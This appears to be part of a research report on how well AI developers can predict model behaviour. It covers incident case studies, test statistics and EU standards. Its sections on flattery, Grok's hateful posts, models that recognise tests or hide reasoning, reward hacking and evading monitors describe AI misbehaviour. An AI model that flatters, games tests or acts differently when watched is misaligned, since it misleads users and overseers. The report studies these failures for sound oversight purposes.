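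Before release, the update generally did well on the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify flattery as the problem, and no launch test measured it, although OpenAI's published principles discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

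User feedback and internal monitoring made the problem clear within two days. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for flattery to its launch process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the other results looked good. It had previously used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

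A design standard might have allowed every change in this update, because each one passed on its own. A process standard that only required testing the combined changes would not have been enough either, since OpenAI did test them together. It would also have needed to require a test for flattery or specify who could stop the launch when testers were worried.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, an xAI chatbot that replies to posts on X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the company said the change had bypassed its usual review. xAI promised to publish the prompts, tighten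 its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

The May incident resulted from a failure to control who could change Grok's prompt, which better forecasting would not have prevented. According to xAI, Grok gave the particular response that the instruction called for.

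At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated software that prepares posts for Grok. According to the company's statement, reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*, the update accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting. xAI saw the bad replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

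To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions to see what changed. It blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", one told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and one told it to reply like a human and keep the reader engaged. When a post was hateful, Grok tended to continue in the same way. xAI deleted those instructions, tested the repaired system on posts like those that had triggered the bad replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

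xAI's explanation leaves some doubt about the cause. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had deliberately told Grok a few days earlier not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Willison (2025) points out that xAI later blamed different lines of the prompt. He also quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change could not push other models into such behaviour. If Bicking is right, the prompt exposed a weakness already in the model, and tests with hostile prompts might have found it.

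It is unclear whether anyone at xAI saw a warning. The company says that it normally tests each new model alone and again when connected to Grok, but its statement gives no test results for the 7 July update, which didn't change the model. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs. A standard should require reviewers to examine the full text that reaches the model, because a review of prompt edits can miss software that changes the prompt indirectly.

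### Faults in the software that runs a model

A model can get worse without any change to its training or instructions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- *Requests went to the wrong servers.* From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 reached servers set up for very long documents. A routine change to the way Anthropic shared out requests then raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misdirected.
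- *Some servers produced the wrong characters.* A faulty setting on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- *The software dropped the best next word.* A change to the way the software chose tokens exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the processors.

The third fault shows why such effects are hard to foresee. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different answers for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes discarded the most probable one. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes gave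 completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model set-ups, so the same request could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and had tried the changes on small groups first. The tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Small faults are also hard to see in a benchmark score. If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, the score falls by less than one point, which is smaller than its standard error of about 1.8 points.

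Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic started to investigate only when the complaints persisted late in the month, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system. It also switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly less efficient. A standard that required tests only before release would have missed the first fault, which became much worse after a routine change to the live servers.

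### Three changes to a coding agent

Similar problems returned in 2026. After a month of complaints about Claude Code, the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* in April. It traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | What tests showed beforehand | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | Users objected, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April |
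| 26 March: delete old reasoning after an hour's break | No fault found by code reviews or automated tests | Anthropic found a bug after more than a week's investigation and fixed it on 10 April |
| 16 April: a system prompt line limiting the length of replies | No decline on the tests it used | Broader tests showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April |

In the first case, Anthropic correctly predicted that quality would fall a little but misjudged how much users would mind. In the second, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once but deleted it at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind what it was doing. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce.

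The third change was a small edit with an unexpected effect. The new line told the model to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final reply. Anthropic tested it for weeks and found nothing wrong. It found the loss only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. It now plans to do this for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, on each model separately. It will also gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

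### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, also from April 2026, describes a stranger side effect. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. While training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did not lower any test score. OpenAI staff measured it after a safety researcher asked them to include it in a study of the chatbot's verbal habits, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026). Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions, which makes the word about 78 times as frequent in its replies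 as in the rest. Training then spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March and removed the training reward that had encouraged the habit.

The habit was harmless, but a reward intended for one style of reply also changed the others, much as narrow fine-tuning had broad effects in experiments. Someone could foresee that general risk without being able to guess the particular habit. This is a reason to compare a model's wording before and after training, as well as testing for known faults.

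### Surprises and ignored warnings

Better forecasting could have helped with only some of these failures. Nobody at Anthropic could reasonably have predicted that correcting one rounding problem would expose another fault, and there was no obvious reason to expect that rewarding a nerdy style would lead to references to goblins. Monitoring and a quick way to undo changes are the main protection against surprises like these.

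OpenAI may not have been able to predict how the changes in the GPT-4o update would combine, but it knew that flattery was a risk, did not test for it and released the model despite its testers' unease. Reducing Claude Code's reasoning was also a known risk, although it was reasonable to try giving up a little quality for faster answers. A standard could require developers to test for the risks they have already identified and to record why they went ahead despite a warning, both of which they could do without much ability to predict the results of training.

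It is easy to judge the launch too harshly in hindsight. Suppose OpenAI's testers had felt the same unease about four earlier updates that turned out well. A rule against launching whenever testers were uneasy would then have blocked four good updates to prevent one bad one. OpenAI doesn't say how often such warnings were wrong, so readers can't tell from its report how much weight this one deserved.

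Incident reports can't supply failure rates either, because companies write them only after someone notices a problem, usually a conspicuous one. They leave out most of the changes that worked, the faults that tests caught before release and the small losses that users never reported. Companies also choose what to disclose. Fortune (2026) found that some Claude Code users still distrusted Anthropic after its April report, and one accused it of having pretended that nothing was wrong. The records of changes and outcomes that would help forecasters could also provide the missing data, if they included testers' concerns. A regulator could then work out how often each kind of warning comes before a real failure.

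## What better measurement can and cannot fix

Poor measurement contributed to several of these failures. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and Anthropic's benchmarks missed faults that its users noticed. Developers may predict badly mainly because they measure badly. If so, better tests would improve standards more than better theory would. Checking this requires separating the errors that shrink when a developer adds questions or corrects the grader from those that remain however carefully the developer runs the test.

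### Two meanings of a test score

Suppose the retailer's assistant answers 80% of 200 test questions correctly. The retailer might want to know how well it does on those 200 questions, or how well it would do on all questions of that kind. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces guidance that the US standards institute published in February 2026, calls these *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*. They have different margins of error:

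variance of benchmark accuracy = W / (n × k)

variance of generalized accuracy = B / n + W / (n × k)

Here n is the number of questions and k is the number of times the assistant answers each one. W measures how inconsistent the assistant is on the same question, and B measures how much its chance of success differs between questions. At a score of 80%, B and W add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If B is 0.10 and W is 0.06, the 95% margins are:

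| | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 questions | ±3.4 points | ±1.1 points |
| All similar questions | ±5.5 points | ±4.5 points |

Asking each question ten times makes the score on this test much more precise but adds little information about how the model would do on other questions. The retailer needs a longer test to learn that. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions on the test, but not in generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of similar questions. Customers will ask questions beyond the 200 on the test, so a performance standard should set its limit on generalized accuracy and require the margin of error as well.

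NIST also tried a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, so a model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 has a 73% chance of answering correctly. With 22 leading models and three benchmarks, the method often gave narrower margins of error, though it relies on more assumptions.

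The method also revealed differences that average scores don't show. A group of models scored about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical fallacies. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. A user could learn which table problems to avoid, while errors on the logic questions were more a matter of chance. On another benchmark, the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models, so questions that the retailer's staff find easy may not be easy for the assistant.

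### Tests that measure something else

A longer test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. They found that many lacked basic support for their conclusions:

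| What the benchmark's authors did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some questions at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. This was a particular problem for alignment tests, which often measure things like "harmlessness" that people define differently. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The review also doesn't cover tests that companies don't publish.

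About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some of their questions from whatever datasets were easily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Another 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which can make a model look bad at a subject when it is only bad at the format. Testing the format separately would show whether the subject or the format caused a low score.

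*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (*convergent validity*) and agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). A simple model treats each score as a multiple of a hidden ability plus error:

score = λ × ability + error

If the scores and the ability all have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Two mathematics tests with λs of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore have a correlation of 0.72. The retailer could check whether assistants that are honest about refunds are also honest about delivery, and whether either score differs much from general ability. A correlation between the two honesty scores would be weak evidence on its own that they measure honesty, because newer models tend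 to do better on nearly everything.

Developers can correct many of these faults if they know about them, but official guidance is still new. When NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". A guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and it leaves most questions about testing agents to other documents. A developer could follow such guidance carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion from the score.

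### Graders that miss or invent failures

A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but judging a conversation requires a person or another model. The best automated tools for deciding whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing are themselves language models, so a grader may share the weaknesses of the model it is grading. Suppose the true failure rate is r, the grader catches a share s of the bad replies, and it wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. Then

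measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

If 10 in 100,000 replies are false, and the grader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones, it will flag 9 false replies and about 100 good ones. The measured rate is then 109 in 100,000, about 11 times the true rate. The retailer can fix most of this cheaply by having someone read the 109 flagged replies. Finding the one false reply that the grader missed is harder, because it is among nearly 99,900 others. Instead of searching for it, the retailer can add false statements that it wrote itself, see how many the grader catches, and adjust the estimate.

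Different detectors can produce very different rates of agent misbehaviour. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic's live monitors blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents inside the company. A separate system that later reviews some records flags one or two cases per 1,000, roughly 50 to 90 times the rate. The two systems probably look for different things, and blocking an action is more drastic than marking it for review. A standard that limited "agent misbehaviour" would need to specify which kind of detector to use.

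### No failures in 100,000 replies

Careful grading can't reveal failures that never occur during the test. If the true failure rate is p and the replies are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a test of 100,000 simulated replies finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that sends a billion replies a day would have about 30,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, its developer would need three billion test replies without a failure, as many as the service sends in three days. If the retailer's assistant sends 1,000 replies a day, no failures in 100,000 test replies means at most about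 one failure a month.

Even this bound is too low if the replies are not independent. Suppose the 100,000 replies come from 20,000 conversations of five replies each, and if one reply in a conversation fails, all five do. The test then contains only 20,000 independent trials, and the bound rises to 15 in 100,000, or 150,000 failures a day for the large service. A grader that misses half of all failures also doubles the bound.

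Anthropic's monitors blocked one in 47,000 decisions, and a test can easily miss events that rare. If the events are independent, a test of 47,000 decisions has a 37% chance of containing none, and a test of 100,000 has a 12% chance. Yet a billion decisions would contain about 21,000 such events.

A developer can learn more from the same number of tests by concentrating them on risky situations. Suppose false statements about refunds happen only when a customer has missed the deadline, and replies to those customers make up 1% of the total. If the retailer tests 100,000 of those replies and finds no failures, the bound on the overall rate falls to 3 in 10 million. But the bound holds only if the retailer is right about where failures occur, and it can't check that by testing only those replies.

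### New uses and unnamed failures

Measuring each subject separately helps when customers start asking about different things. Suppose the assistant makes 2 false statements per 100,000 replies about delivery and 50 per 100,000 about refunds. If refunds are 10% of its work, the overall rate is 6.8 per 100,000. If refunds rise to 30% after Christmas, the rate becomes 16.4, and the assistant exceeds a limit of 10 even though it hasn't changed. The retailer could calculate this in December, but it couldn't do the same for a service it hasn't launched.

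Failures that nobody has thought of are even harder to measure. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, can suggest how common they are. Suppose reviewers find 200 bad replies and sort them by type, and 12 are the only example of their type. Then about 12/200, or 6%, of future bad replies will probably be of types the reviewers haven't seen. The estimate doesn't show what those types are or how much harm they would do. It also covers only replies that a reviewer would recognise as bad, and for a while nobody at OpenAI would have recognised a mention of a goblin as a failure.

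New abilities cause a similar problem. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki expects the next large improvement in prediction to bring more transformative abilities, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet.

### Models that recognise tests

The methods so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of both testing and training.

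The resulting error doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the test questions, misbehaves at rate u when it doesn't recognise a test and at rate v when it does. Then

measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × v

If u is 10 in 100,000, a is 80% and v is zero, the measured rate is 2 in 100,000. In use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate is close to 10 in 100,000. Testing a million more replies would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 2. If the retailer knew a, it could correct the measured rate by dividing it by 0.2, provided the model were no more likely to recognise questions about serious failures than other questions. Tests for serious failures often involve unusual situations, so the model may well recognise them more often.

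Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fall as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家. The larger models may behave better, or they may be better at recognizing when they are being tested, so their lower scores are hard to interpret. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that evaluation awareness complicates the comparison.

A developer can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it suspects a test. But Kaplan concedes that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. A model that never mentions a test may therefore still have recognised one. More realistic tests help. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, GPT-5.2 took simulated conversations for tests about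 as rarely as it did real ones. But that result covers only one model in ordinary chat, and realistic tests are harder to build for agents.

### Measures that become targets

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Suppose a regulator publishes 200 refund questions and limits the share of false answers to them. The retailer could train its assistant on all 200 questions and their correct answers. The assistant would pass, but its answers to other refund questions might be no better. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that AI developers sometimes improve benchmark scores in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use.

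Keeping the questions secret prevents this. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. But even with secret questions, the assistant could still pass by refusing to discuss refunds at all. The measured rate of false statements would be accurate, but customers would be worse off. The regulator could add a measure of helpfulness, but would then have to watch how retailers responded to it.

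### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to reading the models' written reasoning. OpenAI's leaders backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which describes perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

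The argument for the proposal is that perplexity has stayed useful while benchmarks have become obsolete. GPT-4 had largely solved the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, so those tests could no longer measure progress. Perplexity can also be used without guessing beforehand which abilities will matter, and it registers progress whether people or AI systems produced it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, collects reactions, including two from employees of the evaluation group METR. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural basis for limits, and the other employee thought such limits would be much better than ones based on computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

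Better measurement could solve some of the proposal's problems. Pachocki himself says that scores are hard to compare because companies use different test sets and different mixtures of training data. Mowshowitz points out that they also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte document equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one splits the document into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, so the first looks better. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte instead, which gives both models 0.29 bits per byte. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base model, which had a loss of 0.819, with OpenAI's because the company uses the same method of splitting text and had access to OpenAI's test set.

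Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. If the minimum is 0.60, reducing the loss from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same reduction removes only a quarter. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that minimum. If he is right, a regulator that set limits at equal steps in the loss would allow larger and larger leaps without knowing how large they were.

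Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an "excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, and the OpenAI models he compared followed the same pattern. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Pachocki also acknowledges this gap.

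Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game. A company under such a limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text, which is easier than making it look better. For example, it could leave out training text that resembles the test set. A company could also obey the limit honestly and put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

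Kaplan would rather combine several measures:

- capability tests after all training is finished
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors based at the companies
- a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one

These measures also have weaknesses. The capability index builds on the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so training for those benchmarks can inflate the index. Evaluation awareness could affect the tests of evading monitoring.

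The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest, since OpenAI also wants other evaluations alongside perplexity. Loss is one of the most precise measurements in AI, but that didn't let anyone forecast what new abilities would come with a given loss. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, which nobody had predicted. Mowshowitz asks how much of that change was due to the lower loss, given that so much else was improving at the same time. Measuring the loss more precisely wouldn't answer his question, but an experiment that gave the same later training to base models with different losses might.

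### Measurement first, or causes first

Supporters of putting measurement first can cite Johannes Kepler, who worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits from Tycho Brahe's careful observations decades before Isaac Newton explained them. Vinitsky (2026) makes a similar case about reinforcement learning in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*. He argues that developers still use variants of a method from around 2016 because researchers have no agreed way to turn benchmark results into a ranking of methods. Without one, knowledge about which methods work doesn't accumulate. If he is right, nobody could yet write a sound design standard for reinforcement learning, and the first step would be to agree on how to compare methods.

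*AI Behavioral Science* (2026) proposes studying AI systems the way economists and psychologists study people. A researcher could have a model divide sums of money with a partner, work out which goal best fits its choices, and use that goal to predict what it will do in other situations. This requires neither access to the model's code nor a theory of how it works, so an outside tester could do it with a closed model.

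The opposing view is that measurements without an account of causes won't extend to new systems. Kepler's laws described the planets well, but astronomers needed Newton's theory of gravity to calculate how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet. *AI Behavioral Science* accepts part of this objection, because a goal inferred from a model's choices is established only for the situations and prompts the researcher used, and companies may change the model between tests. Vinitsky's argument raises the same difficulty, because he thinks benchmark results matter only if they carry over to another problem people care about. Researchers who want a science of training dynamics go further and would study how behaviour develops during training.

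The fine-tuning experiments support this objection. Domingues and colleagues measured how much flawed data changed eight models, and the average effect ranged from almost nothing to more than half of the possible increase. Repeating the measurements would make those eight numbers more accurate, but the retailer would still not know what to expect from a ninth model. Better measurement would therefore remove many errors in judging a finished system, but fewer in predicting how a choice will affect the next one.

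Policymakers can't wait until the causes are known, though. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. They report that several companies faced a version of this dilemma in 2025, when pre-release tests couldn't rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. A process standard could require developers to decide before testing what they will do if the results are inconclusive, so that they can't treat a failure to find danger as proof of safety.

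## What published AI standards require

Governments and standards bodies have already had to write rules without waiting for an account of causes. Their texts are indirect evidence about predictability, because a committee that knew which training choices lead to safe systems could have prescribed them. Four documents show what committees prescribed instead:

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work
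- EN 18286 (2026), a European standard for quality management at companies that supply AI systems
- the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models
- ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, which the US, Canadian and British regulators published in 2021

| Document | Requirement | Kind | Who sets the figure or method |
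|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess the risks of AI systems and their effects on people | Process | The organisation |
| EN 18286 | Maintain a quality management system | Process | The company |
| EN 18286 | Set measurable quality objectives | Process | The company |
| EU code | Allocate responsibility for managing risk | Process | The developer |
| EU code | Define risk tiers, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Process, with a performance limit inside it | The developer |
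| Medical principles | Test the device in clinically relevant conditions | Process | The developer, subject to the regulator's review |
| Medical principles | Keep training data independent of test data | Design | The principle itself |

Nearly all of these standards prescribe a procedure, as one would expect if nobody could reliably say which choices are safe. But committees also have other reasons to prefer procedures. Members can agree on them more easily, and a single standard may have to cover both hospitals and banks.

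### Procedures with the numbers left open

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, available in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), illustrates how AI standards are written. A company "shall establish, maintain and continually improve the quality management system". Later clauses cover design, testing, data management, changes to the system, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. The draft defines a quality objective as a "measurable goal", but the company chooses the goal. According to a note, the definition of severity of harm "does not imply numerical measure of severity".

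The company also chooses how to comply, either by following other European standards or by using its own technical solution. The draft's example is a maker of fall detectors that develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment.

The draft is based on the "essential requirements" of the EU's AI Act, which cover matters such as data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It describes requirements of this type as defining the results to achieve "without specifying the technical solutions for doing so". A performance standard also defines results, but the draft lists accuracy as a topic without giving a figure for it. The draft uses "quality" to mean compliance with the law, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 includes what customers expect. A company could therefore follow EN 18286 and still sell an assistant that customers find useless.

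ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation's leaders to set a policy for AI, assess risks, check results and correct problems. It also lists controls, from which the organisation selects those it needs. The European Commission decided that it could not use this standard unchanged for the AI Act because the standard's goals and definitions differ from the Act's.

The EU code is more detailed about people than about models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one of the code's commitments, which requires a developer to assign four jobs: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must give the people who do them enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Even these clauses needed a legal analysis and a detailed checklist to clarify what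 a developer should do.

The code requires a developer to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached, and to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the forecast. The developer may give a range of dates. The code doesn't require the forecast to be right, which is sensible given that Pimpale and colleagues' 95% range for one research benchmark covered almost eight years.

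Some developers have written more specific rules for themselves. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The frameworks name particular dangers and set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, but they often don't explain why a threshold was set at a given level or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards require that kind of justification but are abstract, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

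Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model scores 60% on a test of dangerous biology. A risk manager trained on the ISO standards would want to know how much more likely an attack is at 60% than at 50%. Nobody can estimate that with any precision from current evidence, so combining thresholds like this one with the ISO standards would show that the estimate is missing but wouldn't provide it.

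### Design rules that need little prediction

These texts do contain a few design rules, including keeping training data independent of test data. The medical regulators can recommend this for every device because bounds on the error rate, such as Hoeffding's, require it for any model.

The AI Act also requires chatbots to disclose that users are dealing with AI, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains. This is the Act's main rule for a system like the retailer's assistant, which is unlikely to count as high-risk. Lawmakers can write such a rule without forecasting the effects of training, because the disclosure is itself what they want. A design rule about which transcripts the retailer may train on would need a kind of evidence that neither of these rules requires.

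### How a European standard gains legal force

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission requested to support an EU law. Its route has several steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, has existed since 2021.
2. The committee drafts the text, and the national standards bodies comment on it in a public enquiry and normally hold a formal vote.
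3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law.
4. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union.

The citation creates a *presumption of conformity*. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Companies may comply in another way, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements.

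The Commission asked for standards in ten areas. Three (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) concern how well the finished system performs. Most of the others concern procedures, such as risk management and dataset governance, or features the system must have, such as logging.

EN 18286 is the first standard to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms the citation and notes that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A company that follows EN 18286 therefore still has to show separately that its system is accurate and robust.

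### The European timetable

The standards were supposed to arrive well before the duties they support. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records the missed deadlines:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request, with a new deadline of August 2025 |
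| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt an accelerated procedure, aiming for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, and an amendment postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286, while the other standards remain in development |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
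| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (originally August 2027) |

The preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavy compliance burden that prompted the amendment to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

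General-purpose models, which include the language models behind chatbots, have no harmonised standard. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It directs developers of these models to the code of practice, which doesn't carry a presumption of conformity.

### Missing science or slow procedure

European standards are slow in every field, so these delays are not proof that nobody knew what to write. According to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), an average standard takes about six years, and the Commission wants to reduce that to four. The Commission's original request for AI standards allowed 23 months. EN 18286 took about 41 months from request to citation, which was about 18 months longer than the request allowed but still faster than average.

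The remedy that CEN and CENELEC chose also suggests that procedure was a large part of the problem. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they had a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts and arranged to skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry went well. These steps help people who know what they want to write agree on it faster, but they don't help anyone invent a missing test.

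The organisations can publish a standard faster by skipping the vote, but they then deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. The first version can therefore take effect with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more openness about how the standards are written.

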